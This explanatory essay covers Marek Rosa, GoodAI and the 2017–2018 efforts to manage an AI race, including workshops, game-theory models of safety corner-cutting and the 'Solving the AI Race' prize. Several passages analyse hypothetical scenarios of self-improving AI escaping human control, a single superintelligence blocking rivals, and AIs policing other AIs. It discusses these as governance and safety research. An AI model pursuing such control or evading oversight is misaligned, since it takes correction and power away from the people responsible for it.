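# Marek Rosa on the AI race, cooperation and the governance of general AI

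## Who is Marek Rosa, and why did he worry about an AI race while trying to build general AI quickly?

Marek Rosa is a Slovak programmer and entrepreneur who founded two companies in Prague, the video game studio Keen Software House and the research company GoodAI, which set out to build artificial general intelligence. The encyclopedia entry *Marek Rosa* dates the studio to 2010. The studio's biggest success, Space Engineers, had sold more than two million copies by early 2017, and the money from it made GoodAI possible.

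Rosa had planned to make games first and work on AI second. In *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge is a Path to Human-level AI* (2017), he recalled working out that a hit game could pay for AI research, while the reverse made no sense. A small team inside Keen began work in January 2014. Rosa announced the project in April 2015, in *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*, and launched GoodAI under its own name that July. The Next Web, a technology news site, also reported that the $10 million came from his game sales. By the following summer GoodAI had 30 researchers and Rosa was still funding it himself, as he reported in *GoodAI One Year Later* (2016). He told AI Business, a trade publication, in *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016) that this spared the company any pressure to release a product within a year or two. His later worries about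 competitive pressure were therefore not about demands from his own investors.

GoodAI's mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. Rosa was in a hurry because he saw general AI as a tool that would improve every other tool, in medicine, space travel or basic science, and each day without it as another day of struggle with problems it might solve. In February 2017, a countdown clock in the office showed 3,482 days, which put the target around the start of September 2026. Rosa admitted that he did not really know the date. He wrote that it could take three years or thirty, but he expected general AI within the century.

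### What the race is about

Most AI systems of the time were narrow. A chess program could not transfer its skill to Go, and a face-recognition system could not drive a car. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would learn a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones its makers had not prepared it for. In *Marek Rosa*, an interview that the Prague organisation prg.ai published in 2022, Rosa explained that developers of narrow AI know the task before training, while nobody knows in advance what a general AI's task will be.

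Transformative AI is a wider term for any AI powerful enough to change society drastically. Writers often compare the scale of this change to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership included both AGI and sufficiently powerful specialised systems in the term in their report on a workshop that GoodAI helped to hold in Tokyo in October 2017. They defined an AI race as a competition to be first to develop and deploy transformative AI. The competitors may be companies, states or research groups.

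Being first to build general AI could matter far more than being first in an ordinary product market. Rosa's 2015 announcement was a sales pitch and didn't discuss races, but it explains why. He imagined asking a computer as clever as a person to design a better version of itself, then repeating the step until its abilities were perhaps a million times greater than ours. He added that one dollar invested in an AI company could soon be worth millions of times more. If progress compounds like that, a rival who starts a little later may never catch up. The race is then winner-takes-all, which might lead people to take reckless risks to win it.

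On danger, the same announcement was brief. There were risks, Rosa wrote, and they would need careful attention ["when the time comes"](Rosa).

By August 2016, one of GoodAI's four working groups was an AI safety team. Its job was to study threats to the company and to humankind, and to build an alliance of researchers committed to safe development. A year later, Rosa was saying publicly that the time had come.

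### Two pitfalls

Rosa stated the dangers most concisely in *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop, Tokyo* (December 2017). Developers and others with a stake in the outcome "may ignore or underestimate safety procedures, or agreements, in favor of faster utilization", and the technology's benefits might go to "a selected few" instead of the majority. His post *AI Race Avoidance* (2017), written before the workshop, focused on the neglect of safety. It mentioned sharing only as part of a question for later discussion, which was how anyone could induce the winner of the race to keep its agreements or share AGI with others.

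Either of these failures can happen without the other. A company might test its AGI patiently for years and end up with a system that does exactly what its owners want. If the owners keep the proceeds, a few people will still have taken nearly everything, and more testing would not change that. A laboratory might instead release an AGI for anyone to run before checking how it behaves, which could end in disaster however broadly the AGI was owned.

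They do both stem from the size of the winner's prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. If second place were tolerable, a developer would have less reason to skip a test. Sharing the gains might therefore make the race safer as well as fairer, provided that competitors believed before the finish that the gains would be shared.

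### The Red Herring interview and the weapons letter

Rosa explained his worry in an interview with the technology magazine Red Herring in late August 2017. The interviewer began with military AI, and Rosa moved the discussion to business. He said companies and researchers might be so intent on creating the first general AI that they would neglect safety to deploy it sooner. He included his own side in the warning, saying developers should not get "carried away by the vision of success" or release a powerful AI before properly testing its safety and values, although competition and the market might tempt them to.

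Rosa called for "collaboration and preparation". He said companies and governments needed to put policy in place before a tipping point, even if the risks seemed distant. He also wanted safety discussed for ordinary machines, since someone could reprogram a driverless car as a weapon, or the car could malfunction and kill someone. GoodAI planned to contribute a round of its prize competition on how to avoid the bad effects of a race.

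Yet Rosa also complained to Red Herring that some people presented only the hypothetical risks of AI, and he thought panic unnecessary. Asking for policy now is somewhat at odds with calling the dangers "very hypothetical", but the two positions are compatible if policy takes a long time to make and alarm produces bad policy. Two weeks later, in *My view on the recent call to regulate autonomous weapons* (2017), he argued more practically that panic would eventually turn the public against AI and hamper research. This concern is reasonable, though it is also convenient for the head of an AI company.

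In 2017, Rosa signed an open letter to the United Nations on behalf of GoodAI about lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also signed. According to a press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), the signatories included 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries. GoodAI (2017) announced on 22 August that it supported a ban on "killer robots", but the word "ban" does not appear in the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). The signatories asked governments to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Rosa understood the request to cover only weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, not other military robots.

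What frightened him most was the price. In his September post Rosa put a small army drone at roughly $100 and American spending in Afghanistan at $2.1 million for each soldier deployed. A million soldiers would then cost $2.1 trillion and a million drones $100 million, a ratio of 21,000 to one. The comparison is rough. It sets the purchase price of a device against the full cost of keeping a person at war, and it assumes that one drone does one soldier's work. But the figure could be a hundred times too high and drones would still be 210 times cheaper. Rosa expected cheapness to widen the scale of war, and he expected terrorists to attack more often once they no longer had to risk their own lives. (By 2022 GoodAI was exploring drones itself, for gathering information.)

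### Why he thought careful developers should not wait

Rosa wanted general AI quickly and feared what hurry would do to the people building it. He reconciled the two in a few sentences of the Red Herring interview. Laid out in order, with one assumption that he left unspoken, the reasoning is this:

1. A general AI will have the values of its creator.
2. Somebody is going to build one, and it could be a villain.
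3. The developers whom the public knows about have good intentions.
4. Those developers should therefore work hard on both algorithms and safety, and not postpone development without reason.

The claim about values matters most, and Rosa's own statements undermine it. In the same interview he said that nobody yet had the right algorithms for an AI that could learn and keep the values people taught it. Six months earlier he had listed, among GoodAI's open problems, how to stop a self-improving system from acquiring unpredicted goals and how to halt its self-improvement once started. Rosa hoped to instill values by teaching GoodAI's systems through a curriculum of tasks, and he told Radio Prague in *GoodAI's Marek Rosa Part 1* that an AI with a similar sense of the world to ours would be more likely to behave as we want. That may be true, but a system can understand what people value without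 sharing those values. Until someone solves these problems, "will have the values of its creator" describes only an aim. If good and bad developers alike may lose control of what they build, who finishes first matters less than how much time anyone has spent on safety.

Good intentions are no better a basis, because every competitor can claim them. Rosa and colleagues came close to conceding this in the Tokyo report, where they wrote that a race may develop regardless of what its participants want. Their example was actors who build transformative AI as fast as possible to help humanity, which is very nearly GoodAI's mission statement.

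*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses game theory to show how the trouble arises. It models two players who must each decide when to deploy an AGI. If the AGI causes a catastrophe, both players suffer it, whoever deployed first. The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore the same whether a player or its rival goes first, so only the prize affects the decision. Tan calls the range of conditions in which players deploy despite an expected overall loss the "suicide region". This region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected loss grows while the players' decision stays the same.

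Rosa's premise makes the calculation worse. In Tan's game, the danger is the same whoever goes first, but suppose each laboratory believes it is the more careful one, though they cannot both be right. Each puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if it wins and 20 percent if the other does. Winning therefore seems to cut the risk by ten points, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the case for speed seems. If their hurry then adds five points to every figure, each still sees a ten-point advantage in winning, even though the world has become less safe.

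Some models are less bleak. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the loser gets almost nothing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 work Tan discusses, studied players who can still choose whether to race, and found that cooperation is stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, high risk rules out perpetual racing, though hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

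A little evidence on how people behave comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which paired volunteers in a game where each round offered a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Neither of the two hypotheses registered in advance was supported. Players took no fewer risks at 90 percent than at 60, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had made one in the round before. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was statistically weaker. The volunteers risked only their own winnings, whereas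 AI laboratories would be risking everybody's future. Still, the study gives some reason not to rely on the character of developers, since players responded more to what their rivals did than to their own attitude to risk.

Rosa has a good reply, which is that if only the careful developers stop, the careless ones win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports him on the facts: building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and a 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A careful developer who withdraws alone leaves one fewer safety-minded competitor and does not reduce the reward for winning. But the same paper warns that fear of a rival's decisive lead could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes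 further, arguing that racing is in no actor's interests, including the likely winner's, and that deterrence and cooperation can affect whether opponents race at all. On that view, a developer who moves fast is partly responsible for its rivals' carelessness.

Rosa reasoned differently about weapons. He wrote that some countries would ignore a ban on killer robots, but that law-abiding countries need not copy them, just as the police fight the mafia without using torture. This is consistent with his argument against waiting to build AGI only if AGI is a special case. The police can refuse to use torture because they have other resources and can try again next year, whereas a developer who loses a winner-takes-all race may get no second chance. His argument against waiting therefore depends heavily on the winner's lead being decisive, which nobody in 2017 could know.

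Even granting that, the reply justifies staying in the race but not running it as fast as possible. A careful developer with a two-year lead could spend much of it on testing and still finish first. Rosa's wording allows for this, since he objected only to postponing development "without reason", and the need to test a system is a reason. He did not say how much testing would be enough, or what a careful developer should do if it learned that a careless one was about to finish.

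## Why did he want to manage the race, and how were trust and sharing meant to help?

During 2017, GoodAI went from wanting to avoid an AI race to wanting to manage one. The AI Roadmap Institute, which GoodAI had founded to compare possible routes to general AI, held the first workshop at GoodAI's Prague office on 29 May. Six people took part, not including Rosa. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) wrote up the results in *Avoiding the Precipice*, where they told fellow developers that "we should strive to avoid the AI race". Rosa summarised the results on his blog.

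Like Rosa, they expected the winner's lead to be decisive, and they hoped to build trust before anyone gained that lead. Companies would start by cooperating in ways that carried little commercial risk, such as training talent together or working with safety researchers. Alliances would stay open to newcomers, who would join by the same gradual steps.

Their most inventive idea was a kind of "AI safety helpline", where anyone could get free help from safety researchers without revealing who they were or what they were building. It might reach secretive developers who would never join an alliance, but it would build little trust, since callers would learn nothing about each other.

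Afanasjeva and colleagues also warned that some intuitive forms of cooperation might make AI development less safe. They didn't say which forms, but they cited a mathematical model that suggests an answer.

### From avoiding to managing

On 13 October, Rosa and 13 others met in Tokyo at the offices of Araya, a Japanese AI company. The group included academics from Cambridge, Tokyo and Peking, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn and a journalist from *Scientific American*. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote the Tokyo report, which Rosa described as a summary of the workshop's outcomes. Much of it consists of questions and of assumptions paired with their opposites, so a given line may record a participant's suggestion rather than Rosa's own view.

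The change of aim is easier to attribute. One discussion point was that it was perhaps better to "manage or guide" the race than to avoid it, and the three authors adopted this view when describing their plans for the prize competition. They said its title, AI Race Avoidance, would probably change. The title did change, and in *Launch of "Solving the AI Race" round of the General AI Challenge*, Rosa (2018) asked for ways to mitigate the risks of a race. But he was not strict about the wording, and two months later he told Tara Chklovski, in an interview for the education organisation Iridescent, that the point was to "mitigate or avoid" a race.

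The argument for managing the race began with the benefits of competition, which can focus people's efforts and help the best solutions win. Seeking consensus, by contrast, may produce a compromise that is too weak to matter and pleases nobody. Edward Geist had already argued for managing the race in a 2016 article, which both workshop reports cite. Its title stated that it was too late to stop the AI arms race and "we must manage it instead".

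These are good reasons to like competition in general, but a bad product in an ordinary market harms a limited number of people, and the harm from transformative AI may not be limited in this way. A group that included Rosa made roughly this distinction at a Berlin workshop in 2018. According to GoodAI's *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018), competition was "not inherently bad", but competition for truly transformative AI could lead to the two pitfalls. Nobody explained how a company would know when it had moved from one kind of competition to the other. Given its own mission, GoodAI could hardly have asked everyone to stop.

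### Trust and rules

If the race continues, its competitors need some way to cooperate. According to the Tokyo report, cooperation requires trust, and trust requires predictability. People can predict an actor that is open about its values, its goals and how it means to reach them, and that acts consistently with what it has said. By this reasoning, such actors have a better chance of forming lasting alliances. Rosa and colleagues compared trusting them to trusting an AI system whose decisions are transparent and predictable.

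Predictability is not enough for trust. A company that openly intends to win by any means is predictable, but its rivals would be foolish to rely on its restraint. Goals are also easy to state, so most of the evidence has to come from consistent behaviour, and what a company does when little is at stake may not show how it would act under more pressure. A laboratory that keeps its promise to share a training programme, for example, might still refuse to delay an AGI launch for six months.

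The group was wary of using strict rules to make up for missing trust. Companies that find a regulator's conditions unacceptable may ignore them and risk the penalty. The report compared such rules to total bans on alcohol or gambling, which can push both into illegal markets, whereas well-designed regulation can reduce the worst harms. The group therefore wanted to avoid fearmongering, which it thought could lead to overregulation.

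The warning is fair, but if the winner really takes everything, almost any fine is worth paying, and a company might ignore a mild rule as readily as a harsh one. The comparison with alcohol also assumes that developers could build AGI in secret, as people can distil spirits, and the workshop left that question open.

### Making it acceptable to come second

The workshop produced two main scenarios for a race to general AI. In the winner-takes-all scenario, one actor has a monopoly on AGI and is years ahead of everyone else. The historical example was Britain, which had only 40 million people in 1900 but had used its technological lead to build an empire with about a quarter of the world's land and population. In the co-evolutionary scenario, many actors of similar ability advance step by step, as the United States and the Soviet Union did early in the space race. This might happen if AGI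 were a "Swiss Army Knife" of specialised systems, with different owners controlling different systems.

Rosa feared the first path. He told Chklovski that a race might end with only one winner, "and then everyone will have lost", or become so heated that people killed each other before anybody had the AI.

The Tokyo report proposed making it "okay to come second in the race or not to win at all". It described this as insurance, because even an actor that expects to win may be wrong, and so has a selfish reason to want losers treated decently.

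They also borrowed the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. In the Tokyo version, everyone developing transformative AI assumes that somebody else will build it first, or that they will have no part in building it. A company that thought this way would probably want guaranteed access to the benefits and outside inspection of the winner's safety work.

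But nobody has to reason from behind the veil, and a laboratory that knows it is two years ahead has little reason to write rules as if it were going to lose. The thought experiment is most persuasive early, when the competitors cannot tell who will win, which is a good argument for negotiating before a leader emerges.

Sharing the benefits also requires some agreement about what people want, and Rosa and colleagues noted that people disagree even about human rights and privacy. In the Iridescent interview, Rosa speculated that instead of electing politicians, people might vote on society's end goal and then use simulations to find the strategies most likely to reach it. He conceded that small differences between a simulation and the real world could make the results "completely unusable".

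### Why knowing your rival's strength can be dangerous

The Tokyo report committed its writers to being as transparent as possible about their own roadmaps and motivations. Yet as a source for the danger of a race, it cited a model in which one kind of transparency makes things worse. The Prague group had cited the same model in its warning about cooperation.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

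A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and the teams settle on levels of safety that none of them would want to change alone.

For example, suppose two teams are bitter enemies, with *e* = 1, and have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2 out of a possible 2. If both are completely safe, they score 0.4 and 0.2, and the stronger team wins without danger.

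Now suppose that each team knows the other's capability. The weaker team can see that if it cuts its safety to 0.79, it will score 0.41 and win. The stronger team must then cut its own safety a little to get back in front, and the two keep making cuts until the weaker team has no precautions left and scores 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to reduce its safety to about 0.2, so it wins with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

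If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.7, which gives a 30 percent chance of disaster. It cannot tell how close its rival is, and any cut in safety might cause a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both choose complete safety, because with these numbers they gain nothing by reducing safety.

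Knowing each other's capabilities is dangerous when it shows the teams that the race is close, but it can also make them more careful. If the capabilities had been 1.8 and 0.3, the stronger team would have seen that it could not lose and taken every precaution. If it had known only its own capability, it would have run a 10 percent risk.

The model's formulas also give the average chance of disaster across all possible pairs of capabilities. The last row below covers a case that Armstrong and colleagues did not consider, in which a discovery halves how much each precaution slows a team down. This is mathematically the same as doubling the maximum capability.

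| Two teams, maximum capability 2 | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half the enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Full enmity, precautions cost half as much speed | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Openness about capability raises the risk in every row, but enmity matters more. Two half-hostile teams that know everything about each other face a 23 percent risk, compared with 33 percent for bitter enemies who keep their capabilities secret. Disclosure could therefore lower the risk overall if it made rivals much less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can hinder trust, and they found that public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and risk-taking matters much more than skill. But enmity is a fixed number in their model, so the model cannot be used to estimate how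 much a given disclosure would reduce it.

Whether openness serves Rosa's purposes depends heavily on what is disclosed. Publishing safety research makes precautions easier for everyone, as in the last row, and the helpline would have done this without asking callers to disclose anything. Being open about goals may reduce enmity, particularly if the goals include sharing, but reporting how close one is to AGI can lead to corner-cutting. A detailed roadmap may reveal both goals and capability. The Tokyo report recommended transparency about roadmaps without separating the two, though it raised the question of what level of transparency would be best.

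The same question came up at the Human-Level AI Conference, which GoodAI organised in Prague in August 2018. Rosa (2018), in *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*, named the panel on the AI race as one of his highlights and mentioned discussions about whether to publish an "evil AI". (He had also given a talk on the ethics of AI in Prague that spring, according to GoodAI's *SingularityU Czech Summit* (2018).)

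In the model, more competitors usually mean more danger. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, adding a third bitter enemy raises the risk from zero to 33 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favoured merging teams. An alliance that welcomes newcomers into a joint project fits this advice, but one that gives them enough technology to compete on their own might not.

### Unknown rivals and broken promises

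In his post on the Prague workshop, Rosa asked how anyone could guarantee a safe future "if there are unknown non-cooperators". The Tokyo report repeated the question without answering it. The competition didn't settle it either. Rosa reported in *Solving the AI Race finalists* (2018) that the judges found no complete and robust solution among the entries.

An alliance cannot build trust with a group that it doesn't know exists. This problem is more serious if a small group could build AGI, because large projects are hard to hide. According to the Tokyo report, AGI might need a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure, or a few key insights from a small group might be enough, as with the original Google Search. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* that frontier AI may continue to need large computing clusters, which are relatively easy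 to monitor, although more efficient algorithms would make monitoring harder.

They propose verification and enforcement, which the Tokyo report lacked. Verification would let parties to an agreement check each other's compliance, and enforcement, perhaps through severe economic sanctions, would punish cheating. However, verification can expose secrets, and in Armstrong's model a race could become more dangerous if an inspection revealed that it was close. A good inspection would confirm that a laboratory had taken its precautions while revealing as little as possible about its progress.

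It is harder to ensure that the winner keeps its promises. The Berlin workshop report suggests that joint wealth could persuade companies and states to cooperate, first through access to larger markets and later through a wider range of resources. These incentives work while everyone still needs partners. A winner whose AGI could supply whatever it wanted might not need anyone else's market and might be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

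The winner might break its promise to share for reasons other than greed. The participants in Tokyo also wondered how to stop the first developers of AGI from becoming a target, and whether a well-meaning developer might threaten force to keep a government from nationalising its work. An agreement would therefore have to protect the winner as well as restrain it. Nobody may be able to make the winner share afterwards, so the agreement would probably also have to take effect before anyone won, for example by giving several parties joint control of the project while they were still building the system.

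### Would the winner really take all?

Much of this difficulty disappears if the winner's lead is smaller than Rosa feared. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first AGI would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate the world. If AI advanced through numbered levels, an actor at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead may be hard to gain because rivals can steal a model or train their own on its outputs, and a frightened state might sabotage or even bomb a data centre.

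AI that rapidly improved itself could still produce a large gap. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make humans more likely to lose control, in which case no human group would have the advantage. If they are right, the co-evolutionary path is more plausible, and a leader would still have to answer to close rivals. That would make its promises more credible, although theft and sabotage are a troubling way to keep a race even.

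They also give a clearer account of why trust matters. People who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. With illustrative scores, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Trust doesn't help here, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

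The same paper then changes the scores to account for the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation. Mutual restraint is now worth 5, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone still 0. Each side now does better by matching what it expects its rival to do. With these numbers, restraint pays as long as there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will reciprocate. Rosa's emphasis on trust and predictability makes sense in this kind of situation.

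The scores are judgements about which outcomes are better, not measurements, so anyone who expects less from cooperation can restore the dilemma by changing them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also do not say whether to race against an opponent who will race no matter what, so Rosa's question about non-cooperators remains largely open.

### The guess of fifteen years

In 2017, the working assumption in Tokyo was that companies were racing for better narrow AI and for the people who could build it. A widely recognised winner-takes-all race to an AGI that could improve itself would follow, "possibly 15 years" later, around 2032. The report listed several alternatives, including one in which the narrow race continued, so the date was more a planning assumption than a forecast by Rosa.

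People recognised a race much sooner than that. *Against racing to AGI* recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. By September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were backing a slowdown.

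It is less clear whether this is the race that the workshop imagined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that a true race to AGI had not begun, because governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many developers were releasing their models for anyone to use. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had attended both the Prague and the Tokyo workshops and found no good public evidence that China was racing to AGI. Talk of a race therefore began about seven years earlier than the workshop guessed, but whether the race is winner-takes-all remains unsettled.

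Talk of an AI race can encourage one, because a country may start racing if it believes its rival already is. That makes it awkward to warn the public, as Rosa did. Rosa and colleagues answered that if a race is under way, avoiding the subject achieves nothing. This is sensible, but it depends on the race having started, and in 2017 their working assumption was that the race for general AI had not.

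## What did the "Solving the AI Race" competition ask, and what did it produce?

GoodAI set aside $5 million for the General AI Challenge and expected to award it over several years. In the first round, which opened in February 2017, entrants had to build a program that learned gradually, using its existing skills to pick up new ones faster. This round did not concern the AI race. Facebook's AI researchers supplied the test platform, according to Quartz's *There’s $5 million in prize money to build Facebook’s vision*. More than 500 people registered, but the jury chose no winner. It split the $7,000 second prize among four finalists, one of them a former NASA astronaut, according to GoodAI's *Round results*.

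Rosa (2017) announced that the second round, on the AI race, would open that November, but GoodAI postponed it so that partners and the public could help design it. "Solving the AI Race" ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018, and Rosa announced the results on 18 July.

### An open question and a small prize

The main task was to find one or more solutions that would reduce the risks of an AI race, meaning both of Rosa's pitfalls. GoodAI also wanted to raise awareness, understand the race better and collect the widest possible range of ideas. At the launch, Rosa complained that countries and businesses were treating AI as a strategic issue while practical steps on safety and governance were lacking, as Danaylov reported in *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge* (2018).

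The rules were loose. Entrants could submit a policy for immediate use, an answer to one question about the race, a framework for analysing it, a roadmap, a proposal for a doctoral project, or a "meta-solution", which meant a better way of approaching the whole problem. An entrant could therefore win without proposing anything for a developer to do. Each entry needed a summary of no more than two pages, and a longer paper could follow.

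An advisory board of 17 people helped create the round. Rosa listed members from Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent and NVIDIA, along with academics such as Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It was an impressive board for a small Prague company, but advising on the competition did not commit the members' employers to follow its results.

The prizes came to $15,000, or 0.3 percent of the $5 million fund. That March, *Solving the AI Race* (Afanasjeva, 2018) still presented the $5 million as money for "the following years". But GoodAI later described the Challenge as having had two rounds, which together paid out $22,000. GoodAI also supported a few outside projects under the Challenge's name. A few thousand dollars is a fair reward for a good essay, but it would not pay anyone to test the essay's idea.

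### How the judges scored the entries

GoodAI registered 194 people from 41 countries and received 59 entries. Its staff read them all, removed the entrants' names and passed a shortlist to five judges. *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* lists the judges as Rosa, the academics Danit Gal, Virginia Dignum and Roman Yampolskiy, and Rodolfo Rosini of the start-up investor Zeroth.ai. They scored the entries separately to avoid influencing each other, then met to add up the results.

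Each entry received between 0 and 3 points on five criteria:

- Impact: how far could it improve the chances of a good future for humanity?
- Feasibility: how practical would it be to carry out?
- Acceptance: how likely were the people and organisations involved to agree to it?
- Integrity: was it ethical, and did it respect different values?
- Novelty: had anyone suggested it before?

The acceptance score reflected Rosa's interest in voluntary cooperation. For a strategy, the judges had to estimate the chance that developers would publicly pledge to follow it. An international ban backed by air strikes might have earned three points for impact but none for acceptance. The integrity criterion also favoured voluntary cooperation, because ideally a solution would not disadvantage anybody. Any penalty for cheating disadvantages the cheater, so GoodAI presumably had only honest participants in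 mind.

It is also easier to get developers to pledge than to get them to comply. None of the criteria directly covered whether a scheme would survive one developer's refusal to join, although a judge could have taken off points for that under impact or feasibility. The novelty criterion may have made this weakness slightly worse, since inspections and sanctions are old ideas and would score lower than an untried one.

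GoodAI had planned a tougher test of whether AI companies would accept the proposals. In November 2017, Afanasjeva and colleagues wrote that industry leaders would evaluate the ten best entries and award a separate "business acceptance" prize. The announcements of the results mention only one panel and one set of prizes, so GoodAI seems to have dropped the idea. This was a loss, because the judges had to guess what AI companies would accept.

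Three entries won $3,000 each and three runners-up won $2,000. David Klimek was a runner-up, but GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* also lists him among the winners by mistake, with his name above David Denkenberger's biography.

### Bans, AI police and open networks

Denkenberger, an engineer, shared a top prize with Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on existential risk. They started from the fact that making one AI safe does not make the next one safe. *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* calls this a local solution, as opposed to a global solution, which would prevent any AI on Earth from being dangerous. They sorted global solutions into four groups, according to whether the world ends up with no advanced AI, one, many, or a kind that includes humans.

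Turchin and Denkenberger thought the "no AI" approach would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspectors for laboratories and sanctions or military force for countries that resisted. The agency might even need cyber or nuclear weapons. They saw little chance of governments agreeing to this before a spectacular accident, and concluded that the approach was immoral and ineffective.

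A single superintelligent AI could end the race by stopping anyone from building another. But if an American AI shut down a Chinese project, that would be an act of war. Even the intention to build such a system might provoke a nuclear strike.

A network of many AIs is the gentlest of these options. Developers would share their ideas, data and results, which would keep them ahead of anyone who refused to share, and their AIs would police newcomers much as the immune system attacks cancer. However, Turchin and Denkenberger concede that an outsider could keep up by using the group's open research and giving nothing back. A single AI might also create a deadly virus before the others could react.

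The network also needs many teams at about the same level, which is a problem because more teams usually means more danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Turchin and Denkenberger knew the model and accepted that extra teams make it more likely that one of them will be very careless. They hoped that the AIs would balance each other afterwards, but that does not help if the first careless team has already caused the disaster.

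Merging people with AI, such as through brain implants or by copying a human mind into a computer, depended on technology that the paper describes as far off. Its most practical suggestion is that safety researchers could sell their methods as a product, with training and support, because most developers would like their AI to do what they want. This could reach a company that would never join an alliance. It would not stop a developer with bad aims, and it would make that developer's AI more obedient.

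Turchin and Denkenberger recommended no single plan, though they thought gradual progress inside several large companies was the most plausible path to a mild form of superintelligence. Their entry surveys the options and is useful because it shows clearly what it would take to deal with a party that refuses to cooperate.

### When cheating pays

The political scientist Ehrik Aldana won another of the top prizes. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, Aldana (2018) imagined two states, probably the United States and China, deciding whether to join an agreement that would set and enforce safety standards. He argued that the right strategy depends on which of four games they are playing. These are the Prisoner's Dilemma; the Stag Hunt, in which each side does best to match the other; Deadlock, in which both states would rather race than cooperate; and Chicken, in which a race between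 the two is the worst result for everyone.

He then gave formulas for working out the game. In his example of Chicken, each state values a beneficial AI at 10 and puts the harm from a bad one at 9. A state working alone expects a 50 percent chance of each outcome. A joint effort has a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of harm, and the partners split the benefit equally. Honest cooperation is therefore worth 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6 to each of them.

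A state can also cheat by running a secret project of its own alongside the joint one. This adds an expected benefit of 5 and an expected harm of 4.5, so the cheat gains 0.5. Its partner suffers the extra harm and gets no extra benefit. The first state's results look like this:

| | The other state cooperates | The other state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| It cheats | 4.1 | −4.0 |

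Aldana suggested changing the game by convincing the public or political leaders that AI could be catastrophic. If both states put the harm at 11 instead of 9, cooperation is worth 3.4 and cheating only 2.9, so neither state has a reason to cheat. Rosa disliked alarm about AI and might not have welcomed this advice.

Aldana also wondered whether the way an agreement divides the benefits could change the game. In his formulas, a more generous share makes honesty and cheating more attractive by the same amount, because a cheat still collects its share of the joint project. Sharing deters a cheat only if its partner discovers the secret project and stops the payments. In the example, the cheat would then lose 4.5 and finish with −0.4. Rosa hoped that sharing would make people less desperate to win, and perhaps it would, but on these numbers an agreement would also need inspectors to detect secret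 projects.

Aldana wrote that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, resources should go first to ensuring and enforcing cooperation, but he did not design the inspections. He admitted that his theory covers only two actors and relies on values that they may not know themselves. Because of the two-actor limit, the table cannot include an unknown third group.

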